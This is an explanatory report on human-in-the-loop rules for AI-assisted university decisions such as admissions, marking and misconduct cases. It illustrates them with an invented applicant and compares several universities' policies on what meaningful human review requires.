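# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI-assisted decisions in universities

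## How AI enters university decisions

Universities decide whom to admit, what mark an essay deserves, whether a student cheated, and whom to hire or promote. Software now informs many of these decisions by supplying a score, summary, warning or recommendation. A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must take part in such a decision before it takes effect. A lecturer who looks at an AI system's suggested mark and then sets the mark herself has made an AI-assisted decision. If the suggested mark goes straight onto the student's record without anyone weighing the individual case, the university has made an automated decision.

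Much of the difficulty with human-in-the-loop requirements is that they usually apply when someone makes a decision, whereas universities mostly use AI earlier, when staff are collecting and sorting the material for that decision.

### What the systems produce

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which it lists as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a January 2026 report from EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, used that definition in its survey. The definition suits universities because the AI systems they use differ most in the output the decision-maker receives.

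A statistical model uses the records of past students to find which features went along with an outcome. It then estimates the probability of that outcome for each new person, such as the probability that an admitted applicant will enroll or that a first-year student will drop out. This estimate describes how people with similar records fared, and is based only on the variables that someone chose to record, not on the student's other circumstances.

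Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to generate text, can score an essay against a rubric (the written criteria for each mark) or summarize a long document. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) described both uses in American admissions. Virginia Tech had an AI system score applicants' essays alongside a human reader, and Stony Brook University was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that would point staff to details such as an illness or a death in the family. A second reader's score can reveal a bad score, but staff would have to check the original document to notice that a summary had left something out.

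An AI detector is software that produces a score estimating whether an AI system wrote a text. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), a press release from a company that sells a detector, reports that 19.4% of 33 million American higher education submissions, or about 6.4 million, scored above 80% between October 2025 and April 2026, compared with 9.8% in the UK and 10.2% in Australia. Detectors make mistakes, and a score does not show whether the teacher had allowed AI for the assignment, so these scores do not prove the title's claim that students outsourced their writing.

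An AI agent carries out several steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. A marking agent might open a submission, compare it with the rubric, draft comments and enter a provisional mark. Times Higher Education's *AI marking assistants* (2026) says agentic AI makes marking more efficient, but asks what is lost. In *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*, Flaherty and Custer (2026) found that 35% of university technology chiefs called investment in agentic AI a high or essential priority, up from 28% a year earlier. Because an agent moves from one step to the next without stopping, a person can check the work between steps only if someone has designed a pause into the process.

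### One application, five stages

A decision about a person has five stages. The university gathers information, assesses it, decides, gives reasons, and hears any appeal.

Ines Duarte, an invented applicant, wants to study chemistry at a large public university in the United States. Her file contains a school transcript, an essay, two letters of recommendation and a list of activities, but no test scores. Her file is ordinary. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the College Board, found that 97% of colleges require a transcript and 71% make entrance exam scores optional.

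AI enters while the university is still gathering information. A tool extracts each course from the transcript and fills in a database, the kind of work that Georgia Tech, in Gecker's account, began to give to AI for transfer students in late 2025. Ines failed algebra once and then passed it with a high grade. The tool records the first attempt and drops the second. A language model condenses her letters. One teacher has written that Ines nursed her mother through most of a school year, and the summary renders this as "responsible at home". (Some universities let AI collect new evidence as well. Caltech applicants who submit a research project answer a chatbot's questions about it on video, and faculty review the recording.)

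At the assessment stage, a model scores the essay 7 out of 12, and a human reader scores it 8. A statistical model using the faulty transcript puts her chance of passing first-year chemistry at 58%. The office also runs a detector on the essay, which returns 22%, but nobody has told the readers how to use that result.

Then an admissions officer opens a single screen with the grade average, essay scores, prediction, summary and a suggestion to put Ines on the waiting list. He has forty files to finish that afternoon, and he agrees with the suggestion. The university has kept to its rule because a person made the decision, but the officer knows nothing of the repeated course or the year Ines spent looking after her mother.

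A language model then drafts the letter giving reasons, which courteously cites the strength of the applicant pool. The officer didn't record his reasons, so nobody can compare them with the letter. When Ines appeals, a second reviewer can help her only by going back to the documents. The screen the officer used will still have the same gaps, but a reviewer who opens the transcript will probably see the mistake within a minute.

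Marking and misconduct cases pass through the same stages, with AI entering at different points.

| Stage | Marking an essay | Investigating suspected misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An agent collects submissions and matches each to its rubric | A detector produces a score, which may start the case |
| Assessing it | A language model proposes a mark and comments | Staff compare drafts, sources and the student's account; a language model may summarize them |
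| Deciding | An examiner sets the mark, and in some systems a board confirms it | A panel or officer decides whether the student broke the rules |
| Giving reasons | A language model drafts feedback | A language model drafts the outcome letter |
| Hearing an appeal | A reviewer checks how the examiner reached the mark | An appeal body examines the evidence and the procedure |

A detector score affects a misconduct case from the very start, by creating a suspicion that would otherwise not exist. A suggested mark comes later in the decision, when the examiner already has the essay and can ignore the suggestion. A rule requiring only that a human decide treats the two alike.

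### Who has the authority to decide

Formal power in a university starts with its governing body, which may be called a council, board of trustees or board of regents. The governing body usually leaves academic matters to a senate or to the faculty, and regulations assign particular decisions to particular people. Teachers and examiners set marks. In the UK and some other countries, a board of examiners confirms the marks and decides the class of degree, whereas in the United States the instructor's grade normally stands. Admissions offices apply criteria that a faculty committee or the governing body has approved. Disciplinary panels make findings and impose penalties, and managers hire and assess staff within rules that the human resources department maintains.

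Using AI in university decisions can spread responsibility across many offices. Stanford University's *Report of the AI at Stanford Advisory Committee*, by a group the provost appointed in March 2024, suggested a different owner for nearly every question: University Human Resources for hiring and performance reviews, Faculty Senate committees for admissions and grading, and the Board on Conduct Affairs for students' use of AI. The committee also wanted each AI system to have "a clear line of authority and responsibility" from purchase to retirement. These were recommendations to the provost and were not binding on their own.

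Delegation means that a body holding a power lets someone else exercise it, so it matters who makes a decision. A panel may find against a student because the regulations give it that power, but no regulation gives that power to a software supplier. When staff routinely accept a system's output, the power moves in practice to whoever chose the training data and set the cutoff score, perhaps a vendor's engineer or an analyst in the enrollment office, although no governing body agreed to the transfer. A student who wants to challenge the result may then find nobody able to answer for it. Courts and ombudsmen usually decline to remake academic judgments, meaning decisions that only an academic expert can make, and that restraint is harder to justify if no expert made the judgment.

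A decision can be automated and still have a clear source of authority. Bloem and colleagues found that 35% of American colleges admit at least some applicants automatically, using criteria set by a state or university system. No one needs to weigh the individual file, but an accountable body wrote the criteria and applicants can read them. When a model learns its weights from past files, neither is true unless the university takes extra steps to ensure both.

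Students appear to care whether a person or AI makes academic decisions. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a comment piece on a British higher education site, says students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking. Higher Ed Dive's *90% of students use AI in the classroom, Instructure poll finds* reports that respondents to a poll by Instructure, a supplier of learning software, were more comfortable with AI for support tasks such as finding resources than for academic decisions or grading.

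### How far universities use AI in these decisions

Adoption figures vary widely depending on how the question is worded. The lowest come from the College Board survey, in which Bloem and colleagues asked admissions leaders in July 2025 about the cycle that had just ended. Between 262 and 277 colleges answered the questions on AI. A third used chatbots, but only 5% used AI to sort and process applications, 3% to analyze written material, and 1%, or about three colleges, to score it. More colleges were considering AI for these last two uses, 19% for analysis and 16% for scoring.

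Flaherty and Custer found a much higher figure in spring 2026, when 28% of technology chiefs said their institution used AI in "admissions processes". That phrase can include a chatbot that answers questions about deadlines, so the two results are compatible. Of the same respondents, 19% reported that their institution used AI in advising and 12% in grading and assessment. Only 130 people replied, a response rate of 6%, so these percentages have a wide margin of error.

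Loose wording had also produced a large number in *8 in 10 colleges will use AI in admissions by 2024*, a 2023 survey in which half of the respondents in higher education said their institution already used AI in admissions. The difference between that 50% and the College Board's 1% does not show that colleges gave up on the technology. If anything, the College Board figures are now too low, since they predate the tools that Virginia Tech, Georgia Tech and Caltech introduced in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* described admissions departments across the country as turning to AI for essays and transcripts. It is unclear how many have done so since.

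When asked about predictive analytics, 55% of the technology chiefs said that their institution used it to forecast enrollment and retention, and 54% said that it was used to identify students at risk early. But when asked about uses of artificial intelligence, only 21% selected the prediction of student performance and trends. The questions differ, so the gap proves little on its own, but it suggests that many universities do not think of their older statistical models as AI. They could therefore fail to apply a rule about "AI" to the systems that have influenced decisions for longest.

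Institutional figures also miss individuals' own use of AI. Of the 1,960 staff and faculty, mostly American, who answered the EDUCAUSE survey in autumn 2025, 94% had used AI for work in the previous six months and 61% had used it to summarize long documents or meetings. Only 6% had used it to screen applications. But 56% had used tools that their institution did not provide, and 46% knew of no policy or guideline on using AI at work. If a panel member pastes a case file into a chatbot before a hearing, AI has entered the decision, but a survey of official systems will not count it. *Determining What Educational Information Policies and Guidelines Should Include*, a 2025 guide from the State University of New York (SUNY), recommends that staff guidance cover AI in admissions, evaluations and hiring.

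### Where the phrase comes from

The term "human in the loop" began in engineering, where it described a person in a literal feedback loop. A pilot, for example, sees that the aircraft has drifted, moves the controls, sees the effect and corrects again. From the 1950s to the 1970s, engineers studied the person as one component of a feedback system. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. The first focused on displays and controls, the second on models of the whole closed loop, including the operator, and the third on computers that helped the operator decide.

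In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank described supervisory control, in which an operator acts on a process through a computer, and set out a scale of how much authority the machine has. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension in 2000, the stage of information processing that the machine takes over. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history of the field, Wickens summarizes the conventional view of "human-in-the-loop systems", which is that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse, because operators grow complacent and remember actions less well when they did not generate them themselves. He adds that this trade-off is far from inevitable, since he and colleagues reported in 2010 that more automation did not always weaken people's response to a failure. Good displays and training may explain the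 difference.

It is hard to say when the engineering phrase "human in the loop" entered university policy. By 2024, the Stanford University committee had put human oversight first among its principles and asked for plans to restore human control when systems fail. A year later, respondents to the EDUCAUSE survey used the phrase itself when they listed the risk of bots replacing subject experts with no human in the loop.

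The term "human in the loop" carried over to universities more easily than the feedback that pilots get. A pilot who makes a bad correction finds out within seconds. The officer who put Ines on the waiting list will probably never learn how she would have done in first-year chemistry, so he has little chance to find out whether he was right to trust the 58% figure.

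## What counts as having a human in the loop

A rule that a person must take part in a decision doesn't specify how much that person must do. The admissions officer who put Ines Duarte on the waiting list followed his university's rule by agreeing with an AI system's suggestion. He would also have followed it by reading her whole file and ignoring the suggestion, a difference that matters a great deal to her. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) saw European and American law moving toward such a right, but found that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

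### Six ways to divide the work

A university that claims to keep a human in the loop may mean any of six arrangements. The table ranks them from most to least human involvement, using essay marking as the example.

| Arrangement | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides without AI | A lecturer reads the essay and marks it | There is no mark |
| A person judges first and AI checks | The lecturer enters a mark, and a large gap from the model's mark prompts a second look | There is no mark |
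| AI proposes and a person confirms | The model's mark appears beside a "Confirm" button | The mark waits |
| A person sees only exceptions | The lecturer marks the essays on which the model reports low confidence | Most marks go through |
| A person monitors | Marks post automatically while a course leader watches the averages | The marks go through |
| A person enters only on appeal | A student who objects gets a human marker | The mark stands |

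The right-hand column follows a test from Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person in the loop a "gate" because the process cannot produce a decision without her. A person on the loop is a "switch" because the system produces decisions by default, and she can stop or change them. The first three arrangements make the person a gate, and monitoring makes her a switch. The older engineering scales of automation treat this difference as just another step. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer that acts if the operator approves is one step below a computer that gives the operator a limited time to object. Yet if an admissions system sends rejections at midnight unless someone objects, they go out even if the admissions officer has gone home without deciding to reject anyone.

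When a lecturer reviews only exceptions, she checks the essays that reach her before their marks take effect and has no part in marking the rest, so whoever sets the confidence threshold decides which students get a human marker. An appeal usually comes after the decision has taken effect, and it helps only those who object. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) suggests that immediate human review before a decision takes effect arguably puts a person in the loop. On that view, a university that suspended every contested mark until someone had reread the essay would have a better claim to having a human in the loop than one that let the mark stand in the meantime.

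Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems labelled human-in-the-loop are really "AI-in-the-loop" systems, in which software supports a person who is in control. They add that evaluations tend to measure the model and neglect the expert. For example, a supplier's figure for how often its model agrees with human markers does not show what marks lecturers will give once they can see the model's suggestions.

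The ranking shows how far a decision depends on a person, but not how well that person protects anyone. A course leader who notices that the model has marked one seminar group far too low can correct forty marks at once, while lecturers who confirm those marks one by one may never see the pattern. Baum and Laux therefore hold that a well-prepared monitor can oversee decisions better than someone who must approve every one and does so without thinking.

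### Nominal and meaningful involvement

Legal scholars disagree about whether a person who approves everything counts as a human in the loop. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) say that such a person does not count. Their definition requires a machine to do the initial sorting and a person to have some "meaningful influence" over particular cases. Moving a case up the queue is enough, even if it doesn't affect the outcome. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, however ineffective. They chose this wider definition because they wanted to study laws that put people into automated processes without making sure those people can do the job.

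If an officer approves forty suggestions without reading a file, the university has broken its own rule under the narrower definition, because no human was in the loop, but has followed a bad rule under the wider one. Using separate terms for participation and review is clearer. A human-in-the-loop requirement means only that a person must take part. Meaningful human review is review by someone with the authority, knowledge, information and time to reach a different result from the system. If a university has the requirement without meaningful review, the fault usually lies with whoever wrote the rule or set the workload.

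A person can also appear to be deciding when a machine has full control, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call "skeuomorphic humanity." (A skeuomorph is an object that imitates the look of an older one.) A rejection letter with a dean's signature would be an example if no one in the dean's office had considered the applicant. The applicant may then argue with a judgment that nobody made, and people elsewhere in the university cannot debate whether to automate admissions because they do not know it has already happened. Under European data protection guidance quoted in the same article, a "token gesture" does not count as oversight, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

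Adding a person to a poor system does not make it a good one. Crootof and colleagues call the belief that it does the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They give the example of a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no human took part, and that 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them. Reviewers may have seen a different mix of cases, so the difference between these figures does not measure how much they helped. But it is hard to call a process safe when 44% of its fraud findings are wrong even after human review.

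A nominal reviewer can also end up with the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control and warns against "scapegoating". A lecturer who confirms three hundred marks in an evening becomes answerable for errors she had no time to find. Some institutions may want a reviewer to be answerable in this way. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing a process down and carrying liability. Correcting errors requires far more of a reviewer than carrying liability, which takes little more than a name on the record. If a policy does not state the role, staff have to guess which one they have.

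### What university policies permit

Lander University's *AI Governance and Responsible Use* (2026) is a provisional policy, last revised on June 16, and its effective date is still blank. Its principles bar AI from being the "sole or determinative basis" for a high-impact decision such as admission, discipline or promotion, but its list of prohibited uses bars only "relying solely" on AI outputs.

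Suppose an officer glances at a transcript and then rejects an applicant because a model scored her 7, when he would have admitted her with an 8. He complies with the prohibition, since he looked at the transcript and so did not rely solely on the model, but he breaches the principle because the score determined the result. "Solely" is a weak test because considering anything besides the model's output is enough to comply. "Determinative" is a stronger test but harder to apply, because any piece of evidence, including a human reader's score, can decide a close case. An output should probably count as determinative when the person would have followed it whatever it was. The two lists also differ, since performance evaluation appears among the high-impact decisions but not among the prohibitions.

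The University of Arkansas System's policy *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Tool*, dated December 4, 2025, implements a state law and requires an authorized human to make "all final decisions", whatever the tool recommends. This rules out letting the tool's decision take effect by default. The policy also requires training, but it does not describe what the human should do before deciding, so an officer who accepts every recommendation complies. It does not cover the use of AI by students and faculty "in the academic context", which seems to leave out marking.

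James Madison University (JMU), in undated requirements, prohibits decisions based solely on AI results and adds that "a knowledgeable individual" must review and confirm them. Staff must also review the results for bias and accuracy. JMU doesn't specify whether the knowledgeable individual should know the subject, the software or both. The word "confirm" is a poor choice because JMU doesn't say what a reviewer who disagrees should do.

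Robert Morris University's *Academic Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (version 1.0, August 2026) has the slogan "Human first, Human last", but the definition beneath it is looser. It calls for all AI output to be "validated, filtered, and/or approved", so approval alone is enough, and a human need not come first. The rules for teaching are stricter. Faculty may not use AI to automate grading, or for evaluative feedback without "substantive faculty review and oversight". The policy does not cover non-instructional staff and administrators, so its gap is roughly the reverse of the one in Arkansas.

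Victoria University's *AI Governance and Responsible Use Policy* (Australia, current but undated) says AI must augment human judgment and "not replace it". A university could claim to meet that aim with almost any use of AI short of full automation. The policy's operative clauses call for human oversight in proportion to risk and require systems that influence decisions about individuals to "allow" human review. A system can allow review without anyone carrying one out, so an appeal might be enough. Staff must remain responsible for the evaluative judgment of students' work.

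The undated *Artificial Intelligence Policy* in United States University's catalog has the most demanding wording. It defines an "accountable human" as someone with authority and subject knowledge who reviews the work, exercises independent judgment and remains responsible for the result. Faculty who use AI in grading must review the underlying work. In other high-impact decisions, the responsible person must review the relevant source information, consider context the model did not have, and have the power to override the model. The university must also record the AI's contribution, the reviewer, the final action and any material override, which gives an appeal body a record to examine.

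The two arrangements in which a person forms the first judgment satisfy all of these policies. The others divide as follows.

| Policy | Is it enough for a person to confirm AI's proposal? | May AI's decision take effect unless a person steps in? |
|---|---|---|
| Lander University, prohibitions | Yes, if the person relied on anything else | No |
| Lander University, principles | Only if the proposal did not determine the result | No |
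| University of Arkansas System | Yes | No |
| JMU | Yes, if a knowledgeable person checks for bias and accuracy | No |
| Robert Morris University | For feedback, only with substantive review; unclear for grades | No |
| Victoria University | Yes, if staff keep responsibility for the judgment | Possibly, where the risk is low |
| United States University | Only after reviewing the source information | No, unless a committee grants a written exception |

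All of these institutions except Victoria University agree that a person must act before a consequential decision takes effect. They differ on how much that person has to do, and a student can't tell which standard applies from the phrase "human oversight" on a university website.

### What a review needs in order to change anything

When the system's output is wrong, review helps the student only if the reviewer notices the error and changes the result. To notice it, she needs access to the underlying case, the competence to understand it, time to read it, and her own view of the case to compare with the output. To change the result, she needs the authority to do so and the willingness to use it. If any of these six conditions for meaningful review is missing, the error will probably go through.

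A reviewer without the authority to change a decision can only report problems. A graduate assistant who checks a model's marks but cannot alter them depends on someone else to act. Formal authority can also be hard to use, as when an officer may accept a recommendation alone but needs a director's signature to reject one.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the AI system. A chemist can tell whether a chemistry answer deserves a 62, but she may misread the 58% in Ines's file as a fact about Ines rather than about past students. Someone who understands the system but not chemistry cannot recognize a wrong mark on a good answer.

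In Ines's case, the officer lacked access. He had the authority to admit her and knew how to read a transcript, but he could not have found the missing algebra result however carefully he read his screen.

He was also short of time. If his afternoon lasted four hours, he had six minutes for each of the forty files. Crootof and colleagues give an extreme example from driving. In sixteen known instances, Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before a crash, so the driver formally had control but no time to use it. None of the six university policies sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases, although Lander University does ask for "deliberation".

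Independence is the hardest condition to observe. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by other means. They contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning, with an analyst whose intuitions have been shaped by long use of a predictive model. The analyst's situation could easily arise in marking. A lecturer who has confirmed a model's marks for three years may have learned from the model what a 62 looks like, in which case her own reading of an essay is no longer a separate check. A more immediate risk is anchoring, where seeing the model's mark pulls her own estimate towards it. Having her enter her mark before the model's appears protects against anchoring, but not against the longer-term influence of using the model.

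A single decision can't show whether a reviewer is ready to depart from the system's output. A reviewer who never overrides the system may be passive, or the system may be very good. Task design also affects this readiness, since a tired reviewer will be inclined to agree if agreeing takes a click and disagreeing takes a written justification. Baum and Laux recommend that designers show where the reviewer disagrees with an independent benchmark, and that a separate person look at patterns across many decisions, because the person who approves each case is poorly placed to judge a process she is part of.

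For some tasks, a review that meets all six conditions takes as long as deciding without AI. Checking a mark on an essay, for example, means reading the essay, which is most of the work of marking it. But checking Ines's extracted grades against her transcript takes a minute, much less than typing them in, so AI saves time even with a thorough check. Universities can therefore expect AI to save time where an answer is easier to verify than to produce. They should be suspicious of large time savings elsewhere, because reviewers may be cutting their checks short.

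### The lecturer who clicks "Confirm"

The first of three hard cases comes from *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026) by Biranchi Poudyal, who researches AI governance at Charles Darwin University in Australia. A hypothetical university approves an AI tool to help a lecturer prepare feedback. An update then lets the tool propose and upload grades. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software has already supplied the score and the rationale. Poudyal's own concern is whether such an update needs fresh academic approval.

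The lecturer is in the loop, because no grade takes effect without her click, but the click doesn't show whether she reviewed anything beforehand. Under the policy at United States University, she complies if she has read the essay and made the final judgment herself. At Robert Morris University, someone would have to decide whether a proposed grade that she approves with a click counts as automated grading.

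When grading software proposes a score and a written rationale, the rationale does more harm than the score. A lecturer who has to write two sentences explaining a 62 must read the essay to find something to write about. If the software supplies the explanation, she can finish without opening the essay. Disagreeing also takes more work, because she has to replace both the score and the explanation. A fluent rationale may also persuade her that the score is right, even if the model would have written an equally fluent one for a 55.

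Her review is meaningful if she read the essay and formed a view before looking at the proposal, and the form at the end is then just a convenience. If she read only the rationale, the software in practice set the mark, even though the university had a human in the loop.

### The file that no one opens

Suppose a university receives 10,000 applications for 1,000 places. A model ranks them, and staff read the top 4,000 carefully. An applicant ranked 7,212th receives a rejection. In one sense, no system rejected her, because no software issued the word "reject" and the admissions committee voted to approve the final list.

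Crootof and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an algorithm screens résumés and video interviews and rejects the job candidates who do not meet its criteria. If no human reviews or oversees the process, humans are "off" the loop. But their definition counts a human as in the loop if someone is merely able to intervene in an individual decision, and an admissions officer could, in theory, have opened file 7,212. The stricter test in Baum and Laux gives a better answer here, which is that no human was in the loop for this applicant, because her rejection would have gone out whether or not anyone thought about her.

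Whether a human is in the loop depends largely on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator without an operator, which is automatic if the task is moving the car up and down, but leaves the passenger in charge if the task includes choosing the floor. The university might define its decision as choosing among the 4,000 files, and humans made every one of those choices. But the decision that affects the applicant is whether she gets a place, and the ranking was the only assessment she received. Her rejection therefore "relied solely" on AI even under the weaker test at Lander University, and the committee's vote on a list does not change this unless someone on the committee considered her.

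A person did choose the cutoff of 4,000, and Baum and Laux recognize setting limits in advance as a form of human control. But a person who sets a cutoff controls the process without weighing the individual case.

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the notion that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier cases. Many arguments for human judgment rest on this notion. A statistical ranking generalizes from earlier cases, so the decision on the unopened file falls far short of individual justice. Selective admissions fits the ideal badly even without AI, however, because places are limited and readers must compare applicants. A human reader who spent ninety seconds on file 7,212 and rejected it for a low grade average would hardly have come closer to the ideal.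 Binns's argument supports giving every applicant the chance of a human judgment, but it does not show that the judgment will be careful.

### The official who reads only the summary

A dean must decide whether to dismiss a student for failing to make progress. The student's file contains 200 pages of emails, medical letters and advisers' notes. A language model summarizes it in one page, without a score or recommendation. The dean reads the page twice, thinks hard about it and dismisses the student.

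In this case, the dean formed his own view, but he knew only the facts included in the model's output. If it omitted a letter showing that the student spent part of the year in hospital, he reasoned carefully from a misleading account and had no reason to suspect it. This still looks like the most human of the three cases, because he exercised authority and took time over the decision. In the terms of Natarajan and colleagues, he was in control while AI supported him. Nor did the decision breach the University of Arkansas System's policy, which focuses on who makes the final decision.

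Lander University's provisional policy addresses this problem most directly, by barring decisions that rest solely on "AI-generated summaries, projections, or recommendations", but that clause covers institutional and strategic decisions by vice presidents, cabinet members and the president. For decisions about individuals, frontline staff must not substitute AI outputs for professional judgment, and the dean could fairly say that he used his judgment. He would find it harder to show that he met the policy's general duty to verify factual claims against authoritative or primary sources. At United States University he would plainly be in breach, because he had not reviewed the source information.

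Deans relied on assistants' memos long before language models existed, and no one thought they had failed to decide. Relying on a model's summary is similar, but the assistant had read the file. The dean could ask her what she had left out and why, and she might mention the hospital letter without being asked. When a model writes the summary, perhaps no staff member has read all 200 pages. Someone accountable, though not necessarily the dean, has to check the summary against the file. The student can help because she knows what happened to her. Showing her the summary before the dean decides would take little effort and would probably reveal that the letter is missing.

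## Which decisions universities reserve for people

Universities require human involvement in AI-assisted decisions they consider serious, but not in routine tasks such as a chatbot answering a question about library hours. Some policies list the serious decisions, some have staff judge the risk of each use, and others apply one general rule to every decision that involves AI.

### Five policies compared

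Lander University's provisional policy has the widest list of decisions that require meaningful human review. Besides decisions about individual students and employees, it covers opening, changing or closing academic programs, significant budget decisions, and strategic matters such as accreditation submissions.

Oakland University's *OU Guidelines* (last modified April 3, 2026) bar AI from making final decisions about students, discipline or personnel. The Michigan university's chief information officer has approved the guidelines. The University of West London's *Policy and guidance for staff on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) requires a human to make decisions about students and staff even when AI has helped.

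The University of Colorado's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated second draft that still needs the president's approval, would match human oversight to risk. A glance is enough for a poster image, while a legally binding document may need detailed review by trained professionals. Decisions about individuals count as high risk, and each campus is to decide what oversight they require. The University of Technology Sydney's current *Artificial Intelligence Operations Policy*, also undated, does not list decisions reserved for people but makes every AI-based decision "subject to human review and intervention".

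In the table, "named" means that the policy lists the decision, sometimes under a different term (Colorado's "employment" covers hiring, promotion and dismissal). "General" means that only a broader clause covers the decision.

| Decision | Lander University | Oakland University | University of Colorado (draft) | UWL | UTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Named | Named | Named | General | General |
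| Financial aid | Named | General | Named | General | General |
| Academic standing | Named | General | General | Named | General |
| Student discipline | Named | Named | Named | General | General |
| Hiring | Named | Named | Named | Named | General |
| Promotion | Named | Named | Named | Named | General |
| Dismissal of staff | Named | Named | Named | General | General |
| Program closure | Named | General | General | Oversight only | General |
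| Budgets | Named | General | General | Oversight only | General |
| What a person must do | Review and deliberate | Make the final decision | Oversee in proportion to risk | Make the decision | Be able to review and step in |

Whether a university lists a decision is a poor guide to how strongly it protects that decision. UTS covers everything in the table, but its policy also allows automated decisions if a notice tells people about them and gives them a way to request a review. UWL uses firmer wording, but puts it in the half of the document headed "Guidance". The same half describes using AI to make decisions without human input as something that "may be considered poor practice".

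The policies differ most over program closures and budgets. Most universities may see no need to mention them because committees already make these decisions. Lander's approach is safer, since a committee can vote to close a program based on an enrollment forecast that none of its members has examined.

These lists largely omit marks, even though universities decide marks far more often than anything else in the table. UWL's "academic outcomes" comes closest to including them. The University of Arkansas System's rule on final decisions seems to omit them too, because it excludes academic use by students and faculty. (Lecturers there must still follow a companion policy on responsible use, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).) The most likely explanation for the omission is that administrators write AI policies while faculty control marking. The Colorado draft, for example, leaves the academic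 use of AI to faculty governance bodies. Students may therefore have to check the assessment regulations or the syllabus to find out whether a person must mark their essays.

### A draft that allows automated decisions

*Policies on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated draft from George Washington University's School of Business, says the school should get its leadership's approval before using AI to make final, automated decisions about admissions, grades, hiring, financial aid or other matters with consequential financial or educational outcomes. Lander reserves most of these decisions for people, but the business school could automate all of them with its leaders' approval. The drafters compared their text with more than 90 other university AI policies, so they probably knew that this was unusual.

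The draft has some merit because a dean who approves an automated process is accountable for it, as a state is for its automatic admission criteria. A school that forbids automation but gives its staff forty files to review in an afternoon may end up with much the same process, but with no one accepting responsibility for choosing it.

The draft's weakness is its appeal process, which would give people a straightforward way to correct outcomes only if they are "demonstrably inaccurate". Ines Duarte could use it, since her transcript shows that she passed algebra. It would not help a student who thinks her essay deserved a 68 instead of a 62, because no document proves a mark inaccurate. The process can correct errors of fact but not of judgment, so it suits only automated decisions that involve little judgment, yet the draft also applies it to grades and hiring.

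### Why these decisions and not others

The policies contain little about how universities chose these decisions. Lander refers to "significant impact", and the Colorado and George Washington drafts also refer to the consequences for the people affected. But severity can't be the whole explanation. When a registration system gives the last place in a required course to whoever clicked first, another student may graduate a year late, yet nobody proposes that a panel review who gets the place.

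Admissions decisions require discretion, meaning that the rules leave more than one defensible answer. Two careful admissions officers can disagree about Ines, whereas the registration system only has to check who clicked first. Some decisions also need expertise, such as marking a chemistry exam. Some need reasons that the person affected can dispute. A student found guilty of cheating has a much stronger claim to an explanation than one whose seminar moves to another room.

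How easily a university can reverse a decision also matters. It can refund a wrongly charged library fine in a day, but by the time it discovers that it should have admitted an applicant, she may have enrolled somewhere else.

Severity and reversibility determine how much effort a university should put into getting a decision right, which may mean better data, more testing or a quick appeal. Whether a person has to make the decision depends on discretion, expertise and the need for reasons. A university that uses severity alone to choose which decisions to reserve for people will therefore include some that require no judgment and miss small ones that do.

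### Three borderline cases

Suppose a student transfers with fourteen courses from another college. Eleven appear in a table of equivalent courses approved by the faculty, so software can match them. For the other three, someone who knows the subject has to read the syllabus and judge whether, for example, a course in business statistics covers enough to replace the university's own. A wrong refusal may cost the student a term's tuition. Software should therefore be allowed to grant credit where the table provides for it, but only a person should be able to refuse credit. An unjustified grant could also hurt the student if she then struggles in the next course, so staff should check a sample of the grants.

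A financial aid award can matter a great deal to a student and still require no judgment. Suppose a grant pays $4,000 to every full-time student whose family income is below $50,000. Lander's policy would still call for meaningful human review, because it names financial aid awards and its definition of AI includes "algorithmic decision systems". The same formula might not count as AI at UTS, whose definition depends on finding meaningful patterns in data. A reviewer at Lander could only repeat the arithmetic. She would do more good by checking the income figures and considering requests that require discretion, such as one from a student whose father lost his job after the family filed its tax return.

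Suppose that a model sets each award at the smallest amount likely to persuade the applicant to enroll. The model is estimating how little aid each family will accept, and the university would struggle to explain that to the families. A policy that reserves "financial aid" for people treats this scheme the same as one that applies a fixed formula. A policy based on discretion and reasons would leave the fixed formula to the computer and require a person to answer for the other scheme, if the university ran it at all.

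The early-warning score is the hardest of the three. A model estimates which of 900 first-year students are likely to drop out, and an adviser calls the 60 with the highest scores. UTS lists identifying at-risk students among its permitted uses of AI, and Lander gives such a model as an example of a possible pilot project. Both appear to regard the score as support. That is fair for the students who get a call, since a mistaken call takes a few minutes of their time. But the score also determines that the other 840 get no call, and one of them may be about to leave because of a problem her grades don't yet show.

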